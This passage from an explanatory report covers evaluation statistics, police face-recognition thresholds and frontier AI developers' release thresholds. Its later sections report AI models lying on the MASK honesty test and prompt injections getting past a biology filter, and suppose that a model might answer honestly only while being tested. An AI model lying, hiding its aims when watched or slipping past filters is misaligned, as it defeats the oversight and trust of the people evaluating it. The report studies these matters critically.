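Repeated cases from the same person also provide less information than the same number of cases from different people. With m cases per person and a correlation of ρ between the results for one person's cases, the effective number of cases is the actual number divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. If the 200 frauds came from 100 people with two claims each, and ρ were 0.6, they would provide only as much information as 125 independent frauds. The interval would widen to between 67% and 82%. Testers who use bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty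 by repeatedly drawing new test sets from the existing one, should therefore draw people rather than individual claims.

When true cases are rare, mistakes in the labels can distort the results more than any of this. Suppose staff wrongly record 1% of the honest claims as fraudulent, adding 98 false frauds to the 200 real ones. The tool would flag only three or four of the 98, the same rate as for other honest claims, and its measured recall would fall from 75% to about 52%. Label errors can also make recall look too high. If staff overlooked 50 further frauds, and the tool had flagged only ten of those, its true recall would be 64%. A larger test labelled by the same staff would only narrow the interval around the wrong figure.

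### Questions and runs in language-model tests

Generative models add another source of variation, because the same question can get a good answer on one run and a bad one on the next. The International Network notes that outputs can still vary when the "temperature", which controls randomness, is set to zero, for instance because of how a provider groups requests into batches. It recommends running each item several times.

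Extra runs don't replace extra tasks, though. Suppose agents A and B from the earlier example, which both succeed 75% of the time, each attempt 200 tasks eight times. Agent A gets the same result on every run of a task, so its extra runs add nothing and its margin of error stays at about six percentage points. Agent B's runs are independent, so they count as 1,600 trials and its margin falls to about two points. A tester who treated agent A's runs as independent too would wrongly report a margin of about two points for it.

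NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which announced a report on this subject in February 2026, separates variation between questions from variation between runs of the same question. The report recommends considering generalized linear mixed models, which estimate each question's difficulty and each AI model's ability. NIST's researchers applied the method to 22 language models on three benchmarks. The models averaged about 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. Results on the table problems varied more between questions than results on the arguments did, but less between runs of the same question.

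NIST also distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. The interval for generalized accuracy is wider because it includes the uncertainty from the choice of questions, and two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A pass threshold for deployment should nearly always refer to generalized accuracy, since claimants won't ask the exact questions in the test.

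The choice of questions can matter more than the choice of model. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) compares models' answers through an API, the connection that software uses, with their answers in the chatbots people use. In its statistical model, the variance between questions was ten times the variance between systems. Its main finding, that API scores do not reliably transfer to chatbots, is a problem for any organisation that tests through one and deploys through the other.

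Testers can also overfit to their own questions by adjusting prompts and settings until the score looks good. The International Network calls tuning on the data used for the final result one of the "most common and consequential mistakes". As a starting point, it suggests using 70–80% of the items for tuning and keeping 20–30% for the reported score. With a 1,000-question benchmark, that might leave 250 questions for the reported score, which would double the margin of error around a score of 80% from about 2.5 points to 5. A team with few questions might do better to tune less and keep more for the final test.

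When another language model grades the answers, its mistakes need a place in the interval too. Suppose an AI grader passes 81% of 2,000 answers. Counting only chance in the sample, the margin is under two points, so the office might think the assistant had just about reached 80%. Human experts then grade a random 200 of the answers, and their pass rate on those is 11 points lower than the AI's. Prediction-powered inference, a technique the Network mentions, combines the two:

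corrected score = AI's pass rate on all answers + average difference between human and AI grades on the sample

The corrected score is 70%, with a margin of about five points, slightly narrower than the six points the office would get from the 200 human grades alone. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the small human sample, so having experts grade another 200 answers would narrow the margin more than having the AI grade another 20,000.

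## Operating thresholds moved after results: police face search and weapons scanners

An organisation that dislikes a test result can move the operating threshold in minutes without changing the software. British police chiefs moved the threshold of a face-search system twice in the autumn of 2024, first to reduce bias and then, a month later, to get more matches.

### A threshold raised and lowered again

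When UK police have a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from CCTV or a phone, they can compare it with about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. The software lists the faces whose similarity to the picture exceeds an operating threshold. A trained operator reviews the list and passes any likely match to an investigator. The Home Office, the ministry that supplies the system, reports around 25,000 searches a month in its *Summary* (2025).

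*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, reports that after a software update in 2021, Home Office tests found seven times as many correct matches as before, but also more false positives for women than for men. It reconstructs what happened next from internal police documents. In September 2024, police chiefs learned of a review by the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute. The review had found that the system was more likely to suggest wrong matches when the picture showed a woman, a Black person or someone aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold, at which the bias was much smaller.

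Forces complained that they were getting fewer "investigative leads", as the share of searches returning a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. The following month the NPCC reversed its decision to raise the threshold. It acknowledged in its documents that the higher threshold had significantly reduced the effect of bias, but noted that forces had said "a once effective tactic" now produced results of limited benefit.

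The public learned of the bias on 4 December 2025, when the Home Office published the laboratory's results. Wilding and Boffey reported the reversal the following week. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, had heard about the bias only a few days before the results were published. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the regulator earlier, even though it met regularly with the Home Office and police bodies.

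### What the laboratory measured

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes the test of Cognitec's algorithm, which the system uses. The laboratory photographed 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras, and searched for them among about 180,000 custody photographs. The volunteer's own photograph was in the database for 3,513 searches, so the system should have found it. It was absent for another 3,914, so anyone the system returned was a false positive.

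| Operating threshold | Correct matches | False positives, everyone | Black women | White women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 14.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the system returned false positives for Black women almost 100 times as often as for white women, a ratio that news reports repeated. The ratio is less precise than it sounds, because the rate for white women, 0.1% of roughly 800 searches, is about one false match. The ratio also makes 0.80 look like the worst setting, although almost everything else improves when the threshold rises from 0.70 to 0.80. At 0.70 the ratio is only about five, but 72% of searches with a Black woman's picture return a wrong person.

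At a threshold of 0.90 there were no false positives, and the gap between groups moved to missed matches. The system found 97.9% of Asian volunteers, 91.3% of white ones and 86.9% of Black ones. This gap is real, but it causes a different kind of harm. A false positive can bring police to an innocent person's door, while a missed match leaves a suspect unidentified, which mainly hurts victims and the investigation. Someone worried about innocent people could reasonably prefer the gap at 0.90 to the one at 0.80.

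Other settings were also possible. At 0.85, the system still found 97.4% of people, including nearly equal shares of Black and white volunteers, and returned a false positive in 0.2% of searches. Black women still had the highest false positive rate, at 1.2%, but there were too few errors for the laboratory to call the differences statistically significant. If the system behaved in real use as it did in the laboratory, a setting near 0.85 would have removed most of the bias while losing fewer than two correct matches in a hundred.

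The Home Office and the NPCC refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which setting police use. The Home Office summary puts the chance of returning a true match at that setting at over 99%, which on the laboratory's pictures would require a threshold of about 0.80 or lower. The summary also says the bias at the police setting arises "in a limited set of circumstances". If the setting is 0.80, one in ten searches with a picture of a Black woman who isn't in the database would return a false match, and if it is 0.75, nearly four in ten would.

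A false match puts people on the list at risk, and they usually belong to the same group as the person in the picture. The laboratory therefore estimated who would be wrongly ranked first if the pictures had the same demographic mix as police arrests. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women would be 9% of the people wrongly ranked first, although they make up about 1% of arrests. White men would be 29%, compared with 69% of arrests. These shares would differ in practice because the laboratory's database contained equal numbers of people from six groups, unlike the police database.

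### Why a fall from 56% to 14% is hard to interpret

Police forces judged the higher threshold by the share of searches that returned a possible match. This is a poor measure of usefulness because it counts a search as a success even when none of the people returned is the person sought. A system with no threshold would return a list for every search and score 100%.

Let m be the share of searches in which the suspect is in the database, t the chance that such a search returns anyone, and f the chance that a search for somebody else does. Then

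share of searches returning a possible match = m × t + (1 − m) × f

The police figure falls if t falls, which is bad, or if f falls, which is good. Two invented sets of 1,000 searches show how different the reasons could be:

| | Clear pictures, few suspects on file | Poor pictures, many suspects on file |
|---|---|---|
| Suspect is in the database | 140 | 500 |
| Lower threshold: list includes the suspect | 139 | 450 |
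| Lower threshold: list has only wrong people | 421 | 110 |
| Higher threshold: list includes the suspect | 129 | 140 |
| Higher threshold: list has only wrong people | 11 | 0 |
| Searches returning a possible match | 560, then 140 | 560, then 140 |

Both columns show a fall from 56% to 14%. In the first, recall drops from 99% to 92%, as it did in the laboratory when the threshold rose from 0.80 to 0.90. The police lose ten correct leads but avoid 410 misleading lists, so going back to the lower threshold would be hard to defend. In the second, they lose 310 correct leads, and the forces' complaint would be justified.

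The size of the police database favours the first explanation. It holds about 105 times as many photographs as the laboratory's. If each photograph adds the same small chance of a false match, the laboratory's false match rate of 2.7% becomes an average of nearly three wrong people per search. This crude projection suggests that a large share of the lists police received at the lower threshold may have contained nobody relevant.

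Image quality favours the second. The laboratory's pictures were in focus and generally of good quality, although most were taken without controlled lighting. The laboratory warns in its report that scores can change with image quality, so police might need a different threshold for their pictures. Even the right person may score low in a blurred CCTV still, and a threshold that has little effect on clear photographs could discard most correct matches. Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%* reports that a sizeable portion of the custody photographs taken in Scotland between 2019 and 2024 were also unusable for facial recognition.

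The NPCC could have distinguished between these explanations by running the original pictures from several hundred solved cases at both thresholds and a few settings in between, and counting how often the person later convicted appeared on the list. The sample would need to include cases police solved by other means, because cases solved through face search would favour the old setting. This test would have taken longer than a month, but the council could have kept the higher threshold in the meantime, or let forces apply for a lower one in the most serious cases.

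### Human review, an inspection and a new algorithm

The Home Office's main defence is that no decision is based on the software alone. Police must treat a match as intelligence, two people review it, and investigators look for other evidence before acting. According to the NPCC documents, no force had reported a wrongful arrest from a database search by November 2025. But nobody knows how many people the police had questioned after a wrong match.

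The Home Office also asked the police inspectorate to examine the system. The inspectorate's findings, published in November 2026, weaken this defence. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage, quotes the inspectors' finding that some investigators didn't know the results "were intelligence rather than evidence". In a small number of cases, officers had relied too heavily on a match and taken inappropriate action. Some users had uploaded pictures that were blurred or showed several faces. The inspectors also found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

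Human review probably stops many errors, but nobody has published the share of these errors it catches. Review is also difficult because the software picks the most similar faces out of 19 million, so a stranger on the list can look very much like the suspect.

Police ran 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match, according to *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an account of the inspection by the face-comparison vendor CaraComp. If the inspectors counted the same way as the NPCC, forces were getting lists of possible matches even more often than before the threshold was raised. The 74% figure doesn't measure how many of those lists included the right person.

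The Home Office's longer-term answer is a new algorithm from the company Idemia, which it expected to bring into use in 2026. It chose the algorithm in an open competition, partly on its performance in the ministry's tests. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports that, with the same volunteers and any threshold from 3052 to 3981 on Idemia's scale, the algorithm found everyone who was in the database and never returned the wrong person. Outside that range, results differed between groups. At a stricter threshold that found 95% of people overall, the algorithm found 95.3% of Black men and 90.2% of Black women.

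A Home Office spokesperson told Wilding and Boffey that the new algorithm "has no statistically significant bias". In its own summary, the ministry says more carefully that police can use the algorithm at settings where performance doesn't vary significantly between groups. Those settings may be harder to find with CCTV stills than with the volunteers' photographs. Even with good pictures, zero errors in 3,914 searches can't rule out a false positive rate of about 0.08%, by the rule of three. In a database 105 times as large, that could put a wrong person on the list in about 8% of searches. Still, a more accurate algorithm is the best remedy available, because it could let police reduce false matches without losing many correct ones.

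Outside oversight may also become stronger. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) says the government intends to create an independent body with powers to monitor compliance and enforce standards. That body would be more useful if forces had to tell it their thresholds and report any changes.

### Was the reversal gaming?

Nobody had set a pass threshold for the database search, so strictly speaking there was no test to cheat. Lowering the operating threshold can also be defensible. A police force investigating a rape might reasonably accept a long list of wrong faces for a slightly better chance of finding the attacker, as long as officers check the list carefully.

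But the way the NPCC made this decision closely resembled threshold gaming. Forces had seen the results, wanted a better figure, and got it by changing a setting, without improving the algorithm. The figure they relied on rose with every false match. The people most exposed to those matches had no part in the decision, and the regulator didn't know about it. The reversal was therefore both a trade-off and a form of gaming, and without evidence of how many correct matches the higher threshold had missed, it is hard to say that the trade-off was a good one. The first change also came after the results, so timing alone doesn't show whether a change is gaming. That change made the system look less useful to the people in charge of it, and it reduced a harm the test had just revealed.

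### How a system counts as "equitable"

The laboratory's reports of 2025 give three ways for a system to count as equitable:

- Its performance doesn't vary between groups at all, for example because there are no false positives at the chosen threshold.
- Its performance varies, but the variation isn't statistically significant.
- The variation makes no material difference to the people affected, given how police use the system.

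A system needs to satisfy only one of these. The second is weak because a small test can fail to detect a large gap. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) words the rule differently, requiring any statistically significant variation to be "inconsequential" for the people affected. The effect is the same, because variation that isn't statistically significant still passes automatically.

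The 2026 report ties the third route to a national limit on false alerts. It concerns live face recognition, in which cameras scan passers-by and alert officers when a face resembles one on a watchlist. Guidance from the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, suggests that fewer than one in 1,000 people who aren't on the list should trigger an alert in most deployments. The laboratory treats a significant difference between groups as a concern if the worst-affected group's rate exceeds that limit.

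The result depends heavily on the length of the watchlist. The laboratory tested with 180,000 faces and assumed that a list one-tenth as long would produce one-tenth as many false alerts:

| Watchlist | Operating threshold | False alerts, everyone | False alerts, Black women | Equitable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,800 | 50 | 1 in 19,000 | 1 in 3,700 | Yes |
| 18,000 | 50 | 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 375 | No |
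| 18,000 | 55 | 1 in 5,700 | 1 in 1,200 | Yes |

The middle row shows why the limit has to apply to each group. The overall false alert rate is well within the limit, but the rate for Black women is almost three times the limit. In the first row, Black women are still about five times as likely as the average person to trigger a false alert, but the laboratory accepts this because the rate is low for everyone. That is reasonable if a false alert means a short conversation with an officer, but less so if the same woman walks past the cameras every day.

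A limit of one false alert per 1,000 people is also lenient for a crowd. If 30,000 people pass the cameras and ten of them are on the watchlist, a system with 89% recall finds about nine. The limit would allow up to 30 false alerts, so more than three-quarters of the alerts could be false.

### Essex Police

Essex Police began using live face recognition regularly in August 2024 and commissioned two studies of its Corsight system. The first to report, by the University of Cambridge, found that the system was better at identifying Black men on a watchlist than any other group, a statistically significant difference. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) confirms that the force paused its deployments after identifying "potential accuracy and bias risks".

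The National Physical Laboratory's results arrived three months later. At a threshold of 55, the system had found 94% of Black men and 86% of white men, but the laboratory did not consider the differences between groups statistically significant. According to Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition*, the force then consulted the supplier, the police chief scientific adviser and a data ethics committee, and settled on 55.

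The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. The National Physical Laboratory ran a single test for any difference among six groups and got a p-value of 0.15. But its published averages for Black men and white men differ by 7.8 percentage points, with a standard error of about 2.5 points. In a direct comparison of those two groups, most researchers would call a gap of three standard errors significant. There was good reason to make that comparison, because Cambridge had already singled out Black men. The gap may have another cause, though. The laboratory filmed its volunteers on five days, and more of the Black volunteers came on the day when the system recognised people best.

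At a threshold of 55, the laboratory saw only seven false alerts, from three people, and the percentages imply that five came from one Black woman. At 50 there were 21, from ten people, and the difference between groups became statistically significant. Black volunteers had the highest false alert rate at both thresholds, and white volunteers had no false alerts at either. The verdict changed from "equitable" at 55 to "not equitable" at 50 partly because the lower threshold produced enough errors to detect the difference.

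The force's statement that neither study found evidence of disproportionate false identification is misleading, because the laboratory did find such evidence at thresholds of 50 and below. At 55 it had too few false alerts to tell, and the rate for Black women, 1 in 1,200 with a watchlist of 18,000, is so uncertain that the true rate could easily exceed the national limit. A larger group of volunteers would help, but the laboratory might need thousands to measure such low rates reliably.

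The adviser's reasoning is easier to support. He advised against going below 50 without an exceptional need, and against going above 55 because the system would miss a larger number of dangerous offenders. A threshold of 51 would find 1.7% more of the people on the list but add 0.23% to the false alerts, and he thought this was not necessarily worthwhile. The two percentages apply to groups of very different sizes. In a crowd of 30,000 with ten people on the watchlist, the lower threshold would find 0.17 more people on average. The 0.23% appears to come from the test with 180,000 faces, so with a list of 18,000 the same crowd would produce about seven more false alerts, or roughly 40 for each extra person found.

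Essex's decision looks like a defensible trade-off. The force commissioned the tests, paused when one gave cause for concern, and published its threshold with reasons. The Home Office also commissioned tests of the national database, and the NPCC at first responded by raising the threshold. But the NPCC's reversal became public only after journalists obtained the documents, and the database's threshold is still secret. Essex's choice still leaves some doubt, because the force had seen both studies when it chose a setting at which the test was too small to detect a difference in false alerts. Even if Essex didn't choose the setting for that reason, the word "equitable" is stronger than the evidence supports. The force could reduce the doubt by publishing every false alert by ethnicity and sex, and by saying in advance what number would make it pause again.

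### Evolv's weapons scanners

American schools faced a similar trade-off after the opposite kind of error. Evolv sells walk-through scanners that use AI to distinguish weapons from everyday objects. In October 2022, one of its scanners missed a seven-inch knife, which a student then used to stab another student. According to a November 2024 complaint by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), school officials responded by raising the scanner's sensitivity, which is equivalent to lowering the operating threshold, and the false alarm rate then reached 50%.

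Weapons are so rare in schools that nearly all alarms are false at any setting, so the 50% presumably means that the scanner flagged half of the people walking through. In a school of 1,000 students, staff would have to check about 500 bags each morning. At 30 seconds a bag, that is more than four hours of work, and staff in a hurry may let students through unchecked. They could then miss more knives even though the scanner, at its higher sensitivity, flags more of them.

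The schools weren't gaming the threshold. They had just seen the harm a missed weapon can do, they had to deal with the extra alarms themselves, and they had no pass threshold to protect. They made a trade-off, though probably a poor one if half the students set off the alarm. If they had tried each setting with hidden test knives and ordinary school bags before the stabbing, they would have known what to expect.

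The FTC alleged that Evolv had deceptively advertised its scanners as able to detect weapons and ignore harmless items such as laptops and water bottles. Each claim may be close to true at some setting, the first at a high sensitivity and the second at a lower one, but a buyer needs both error rates at the same setting. Advertising the best error rate from each setting would be a form of threshold gaming that doesn't require moving the threshold. Evolv settled the case, and the settlement barred it from making unsupported claims and let some schools cancel their contracts.

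## Release thresholds at frontier AI developers, and their revision

The British police chiefs and the American schools had no pass threshold when they changed their settings. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, write down release conditions in advance, and at least twelve have published theirs. But the company that writes the conditions usually also runs the tests, decides whether a model has passed, and can change the conditions later.

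### How developers set release conditions

The most common condition for release is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the developer has said a model needs stronger safeguards. Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in 2023. It tests new models for abilities such as helping someone build a biological weapon. Anthropic explained in May 2025 that it must apply a stricter "AI Safety Level" (ASL) if a model has reached a threshold, or if the company can't yet show that the model is well below one. Each level includes deployment safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous answers, and security against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The company can still release a model that has reached a threshold, but it must first apply the stricter safeguards.

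*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should pair each capability threshold with a threshold for safeguards. For example, if a model beats human experts on a virology test, its filters might have to stop 95% of requests for help with dangerous pathogens. A developer that couldn't reach 95% would pause. Both thresholds should follow from a stated risk tolerance, the largest probability of a given harm that the developer will accept.

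Some developers also set limits on a model's measured behaviour, such as how often it lies in a test. As with the welfare office's cap on false positives, a model that exceeds the limit should not be released.

Developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic" risks can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice, which calls for risk acceptance criteria. xAI, which makes the Grok models, follows the code's terms in its latest framework. It undertakes to assess each systemic risk against its criteria, add a safety margin, and proceed only if it finds both the individual risks and the overall risk acceptable (xAI, 2026). It doesn't publish a level at which a risk would become unacceptable.

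### Why most thresholds are verbal

It is very hard to check whether a model meets a numerical risk tolerance. Suppose a developer accepts at most a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that its model enables a mass-casualty attack. It guesses that 1,000 people a year will ask for help with one, that 5% will get past the filters, and that the help will turn 1 in 1,000 of those attempts into a success. That gives 0.05 attacks a year, or about a 1 in 20 chance, so the model fails. If the last guess is 1 in 100,000 instead, the chance is 1 in 2,000 and the model passes. Nobody has data that could show which guess is closer, because such attacks are extremely rare and the models are new.

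Test scores are easier to measure, but it is unclear what they imply about risk. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reports that Grok 4 scored 60% on a virology test on which human experts score 22%. The company comments that high scores on such tests show a greater capability to enable weapons development, "not necessarily increased risk", and relies on filters to prevent misuse. If xAI had set a limit at the experts' level, Grok 4 would have far exceeded it, and the company would have had to hold the model back or explain why the limit was wrong.

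Developers therefore tend to describe capability thresholds in words. One of Anthropic's was the ability to "fully automate" the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but conceded in the public log of changes to its policy that ruling it out required assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026).

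Verbal thresholds also leave companies more freedom, which is probably part of their appeal. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. All twelve companies they studied scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, often because they used words like "severe" and "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. In August 2025, xAI defined a catastrophe as more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but described the probability that concerned it only as "foreseeable and non-trivial".

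### xAI's limit on dishonesty

In the same framework, xAI (2025) said it would deploy a system only if its "dishonesty rate" on the MASK test was below 1 in 2 and it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry.

MASK has 1,000 questions. For each one, the tester first puts the model in a situation where lying would be useful. In one example, the model plays a marketing assistant at a zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. The tester then asks about the same fact in a neutral setting, to find out what the model believes, and compares the two answers. The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model has a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it.

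Here are the published results:

| Model | Date of results | Dishonesty rate | Version of the test | Limit in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | August 2025 | 43% | MASK | 50% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | August 2025 | 71.9% | MASK | 50% |
| Grok 4.1, with reasoning | November 2025 | 49% | MASK | 50% |
| Grok 4.1, without reasoning | November 2025 | 46% | MASK | 50% |
| Grok 4.20 | April 2026 | 27% | "Modified" MASK | 50% |
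| Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | 0.67% | MASK-Rectified | None |
| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | 1.90% | MASK-Rectified | None |

The framework and Grok 4's model card are both dated 20 August 2025, so xAI presumably knew that its main model scored 43% when it published a limit of 50%. The threshold may therefore be circular, meaning that xAI set it to fit a score it already had. A round figure like 50% is weaker evidence of this than 44% would have been, but xAI gave no reason for choosing it.

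The first new model failed within a week. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), dated 26 August, reports a rate of 71.9%, which is far too high to be due to chance in a test of 1,000 questions. xAI released the model anyway. It wrote that the result did "not currently pose serious concerns" because the model was meant for programming and it didn't expect people to use it widely as a general assistant. Elsewhere in the card, xAI said it ran most of the same safety tests as on Grok 4 because people could use the model as a general-purpose chatbot.

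The card doesn't mention the limit. xAI could have cited another passage in its framework, which allowed that the benefits of some releases might outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark. Such an exception can be sensible, but it means "less than 1 out of 2" was never a firm condition. If xAI had openly invoked the exception and said who approved it, readers could at least have judged the reasons.

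Grok 4 Fast, a more efficient model, had a similar problem. Microsoft's catalogue page *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning* gives a rate of 47% with reasoning turned on and 63% without, so whether the model met the limit depended on that setting.

xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports a lying rate of 49% for the version that reasons before answering, narrowly below the 50% limit. With 1,000 questions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 52%, so the model passes if only the score must be below 50% but fails if the whole interval must be. The company reported that training the model to be honest had reduced lying, yet both versions of Grok 4.1 lied more often than Grok 4. This increase was allowed under the 50% limit but would have broken a rule that no model may be worse than its predecessor.

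It is harder to say whether Grok 4.1 met the limit on restricted questions. Its input filter missed 3% of direct questions about restricted biology, but 20% when testers added a prompt injection (text designed to trick the system). The model might still have refused some of the questions that got through. The framework doesn't specify whether the 1 in 20 limit covers such attacks, which people who want a weapon are likely to try.

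### What MASK measures

The framework used the MASK limit to manage the risk of people losing control of an AI system. Critics objected that the test has little to do with that risk. MASK mostly measures whether a model will go along with a role or instruction that calls for a false statement. A model that is too obliging may do badly on it without having any aims of its own. A model with hidden aims might recognise the test and answer honestly until it was in use. xAI made part of this argument in the framework itself, warning that a system may behave differently if it can tell it is being tested.

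Critics also thought the limit was far too lenient. A model can stay below it while lying on 49% of the questions, and it doesn't have to answer the other 51% honestly, because refusals and evasive answers also count as not lying. Grok 2, an earlier model, for example, lied on 63% of the questions and was honest on only 14%.

The objections are persuasive on loss of control, but a high rate is still bad for users who want truthful answers.

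### How the limit disappeared

xAI (2025) kept both limits word for word when it revised its framework in December. The following April, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) gave a rate of 27%, next to 43% for Grok 4, and described the new model as significantly more honest. But the company had used a "modified version" of MASK without explaining the changes, and Grok 4's figure is the same as in the original test. The improvement may well be real, but a reader can't tell how much of it comes from the new version of the test. The card gives no result for the mode in which several agents work together, because the test interferes with their instructions.

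xAI's June 2026 framework contains neither limit. It refers instead to "risk tiers" and to a final decision that reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". Two weeks later, xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) reported a dishonesty rate of 0.67% on MASK-Rectified, which doesn't count a false answer as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. xAI now tracks the rate as "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result".

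The new grading rule is defensible, since a model that plays a zoo employee isn't necessarily trying to deceive anyone. But the fall from 27% to 0.67% could come from a better model, the new rule or both. Regrading the older models' answers under the new rule would show which.

xAI probably didn't need to drop the limit to release Grok 4.5, so this doesn't look like an attempt to rescue a failing model. The change matters more for later ones. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) shows the rate rising to 1.90%, which is still low, but the company no longer publishes any figure at which it would hold a model back.

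The old limit had faults, but anyone could compare 71.9% with 50% and see that a model had failed. An outsider would have struggled to show such a failure under the June wording.

### Anthropic's exemption for insiders

Anthropic's change log makes its revisions easier to follow, and parts of it are frank. In October 2024 the company reported that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, explaining that this would avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. The explanation is reasonable, but the company still relaxed a requirement after missing it.

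Anthropic made a more controversial change on 14 May 2025. Its ASL-3 security standard is meant to stop sophisticated non-state attackers, such as organised criminals, from stealing a model's weights. The standard already did not cover highly sophisticated insiders acting for a state. Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders, as well as any insider compromised by a state. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 as a precaution, because it hadn't yet determined whether the model required that level.

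Critics accused Anthropic of weakening its security standard at the last minute in order to meet it. The exemption applied to employees with access to "systems that process model weights", a group that might include a large share of the technical staff, and criminals often break into companies by hacking an employee's account. The critics also suspected that Anthropic's security had fallen short of the old standard, since the company would otherwise have had little reason to change it.

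Anthropic called the revision minor. It argued that the main danger at this level is amateurs getting help with weapons, and that stolen weights add little to that danger. It also argued that the risks from a model able to do a junior researcher's job don't depend on theft either. The critics replied that thieves might take a valuable model for other reasons and then spread it widely.

The announcement partly supports the critics. Anthropic described more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights, but listed "more sophisticated insider threats" among the areas it still wanted to improve. This doesn't prove that the company was in breach, because it could have met the old standard through temporary measures that were too burdensome to keep. A dated assessment of its security against the old wording would show whether it had complied.

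### Version 3 and the commitment to pause

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy implied that the company would stop developing and deploying more capable models if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place. Version 3.0, from February 2026, no longer does. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, explains that stronger protection against theft by states is now a recommendation to the whole industry, no longer something Anthropic promises to do alone. The company kept its existing ASL-3 protections. It also promised a risk report every three to six months and a public list of safety goals that it does not treat as hard commitments.

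Anthropic gave two main reasons. If it paused while its competitors carried on, less careful developers might take the lead, and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It also said that the old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause.

The second reason matters to anyone who sets thresholds, because the people who judge whether a model has crossed a vague threshold are under pressure to say no when crossing it would trigger burdensome requirements. Two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic had written that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models could replace an entry-level researcher. The new version dropped that threshold and kept a more demanding one, a model able to compress two years of AI progress into one. This removed a requirement Anthropic might soon have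 faced, to produce an "affirmative case" about misalignment risks once a model crossed the lower threshold. Anthropic did still address the subject in a published report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6.

It is unclear how much the old commitment was worth. An escape clause let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor reached the same threshold without equivalent protections, and Williams and Freund already thought a pause unlikely. They conclude that an honest policy is better than a promise the company wouldn't keep. They also acknowledge that the promise increased the damage to Anthropic's reputation if it released a model without adequate safeguards. Anthropic is unlikely to face the same outcry if it publishes a risk report that rates the danger as too high and justifies going ahead anyway.

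In version 3.1, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks pausing is appropriate. This does not commit the company to pausing when it would prefer not to, which is when such a commitment is most useful.

### OpenAI's clause about competitors

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets "High" and "Critical" capability thresholds that call for stronger safeguards. When it updated the framework in April 2025, OpenAI added that it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It set itself four conditions:

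- confirm rigorously that the risk landscape has changed;
- acknowledge the adjustment publicly;
- assess that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- keep its safeguards at a "more protective" level, presumably than the competitor's.

Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, says the framework as a whole "isn't much of a commitment" and that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to models at the Critical level. OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks when it published a separate document for Californian and EU rules in May 2026.

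The duty to announce any adjustment is valuable because it rules out a quiet change like the one British police chiefs made. The third condition is weaker than it sounds. Once one dangerous model is on the market, a second may add little to the overall risk, so a company could nearly always argue that its own contribution is small.

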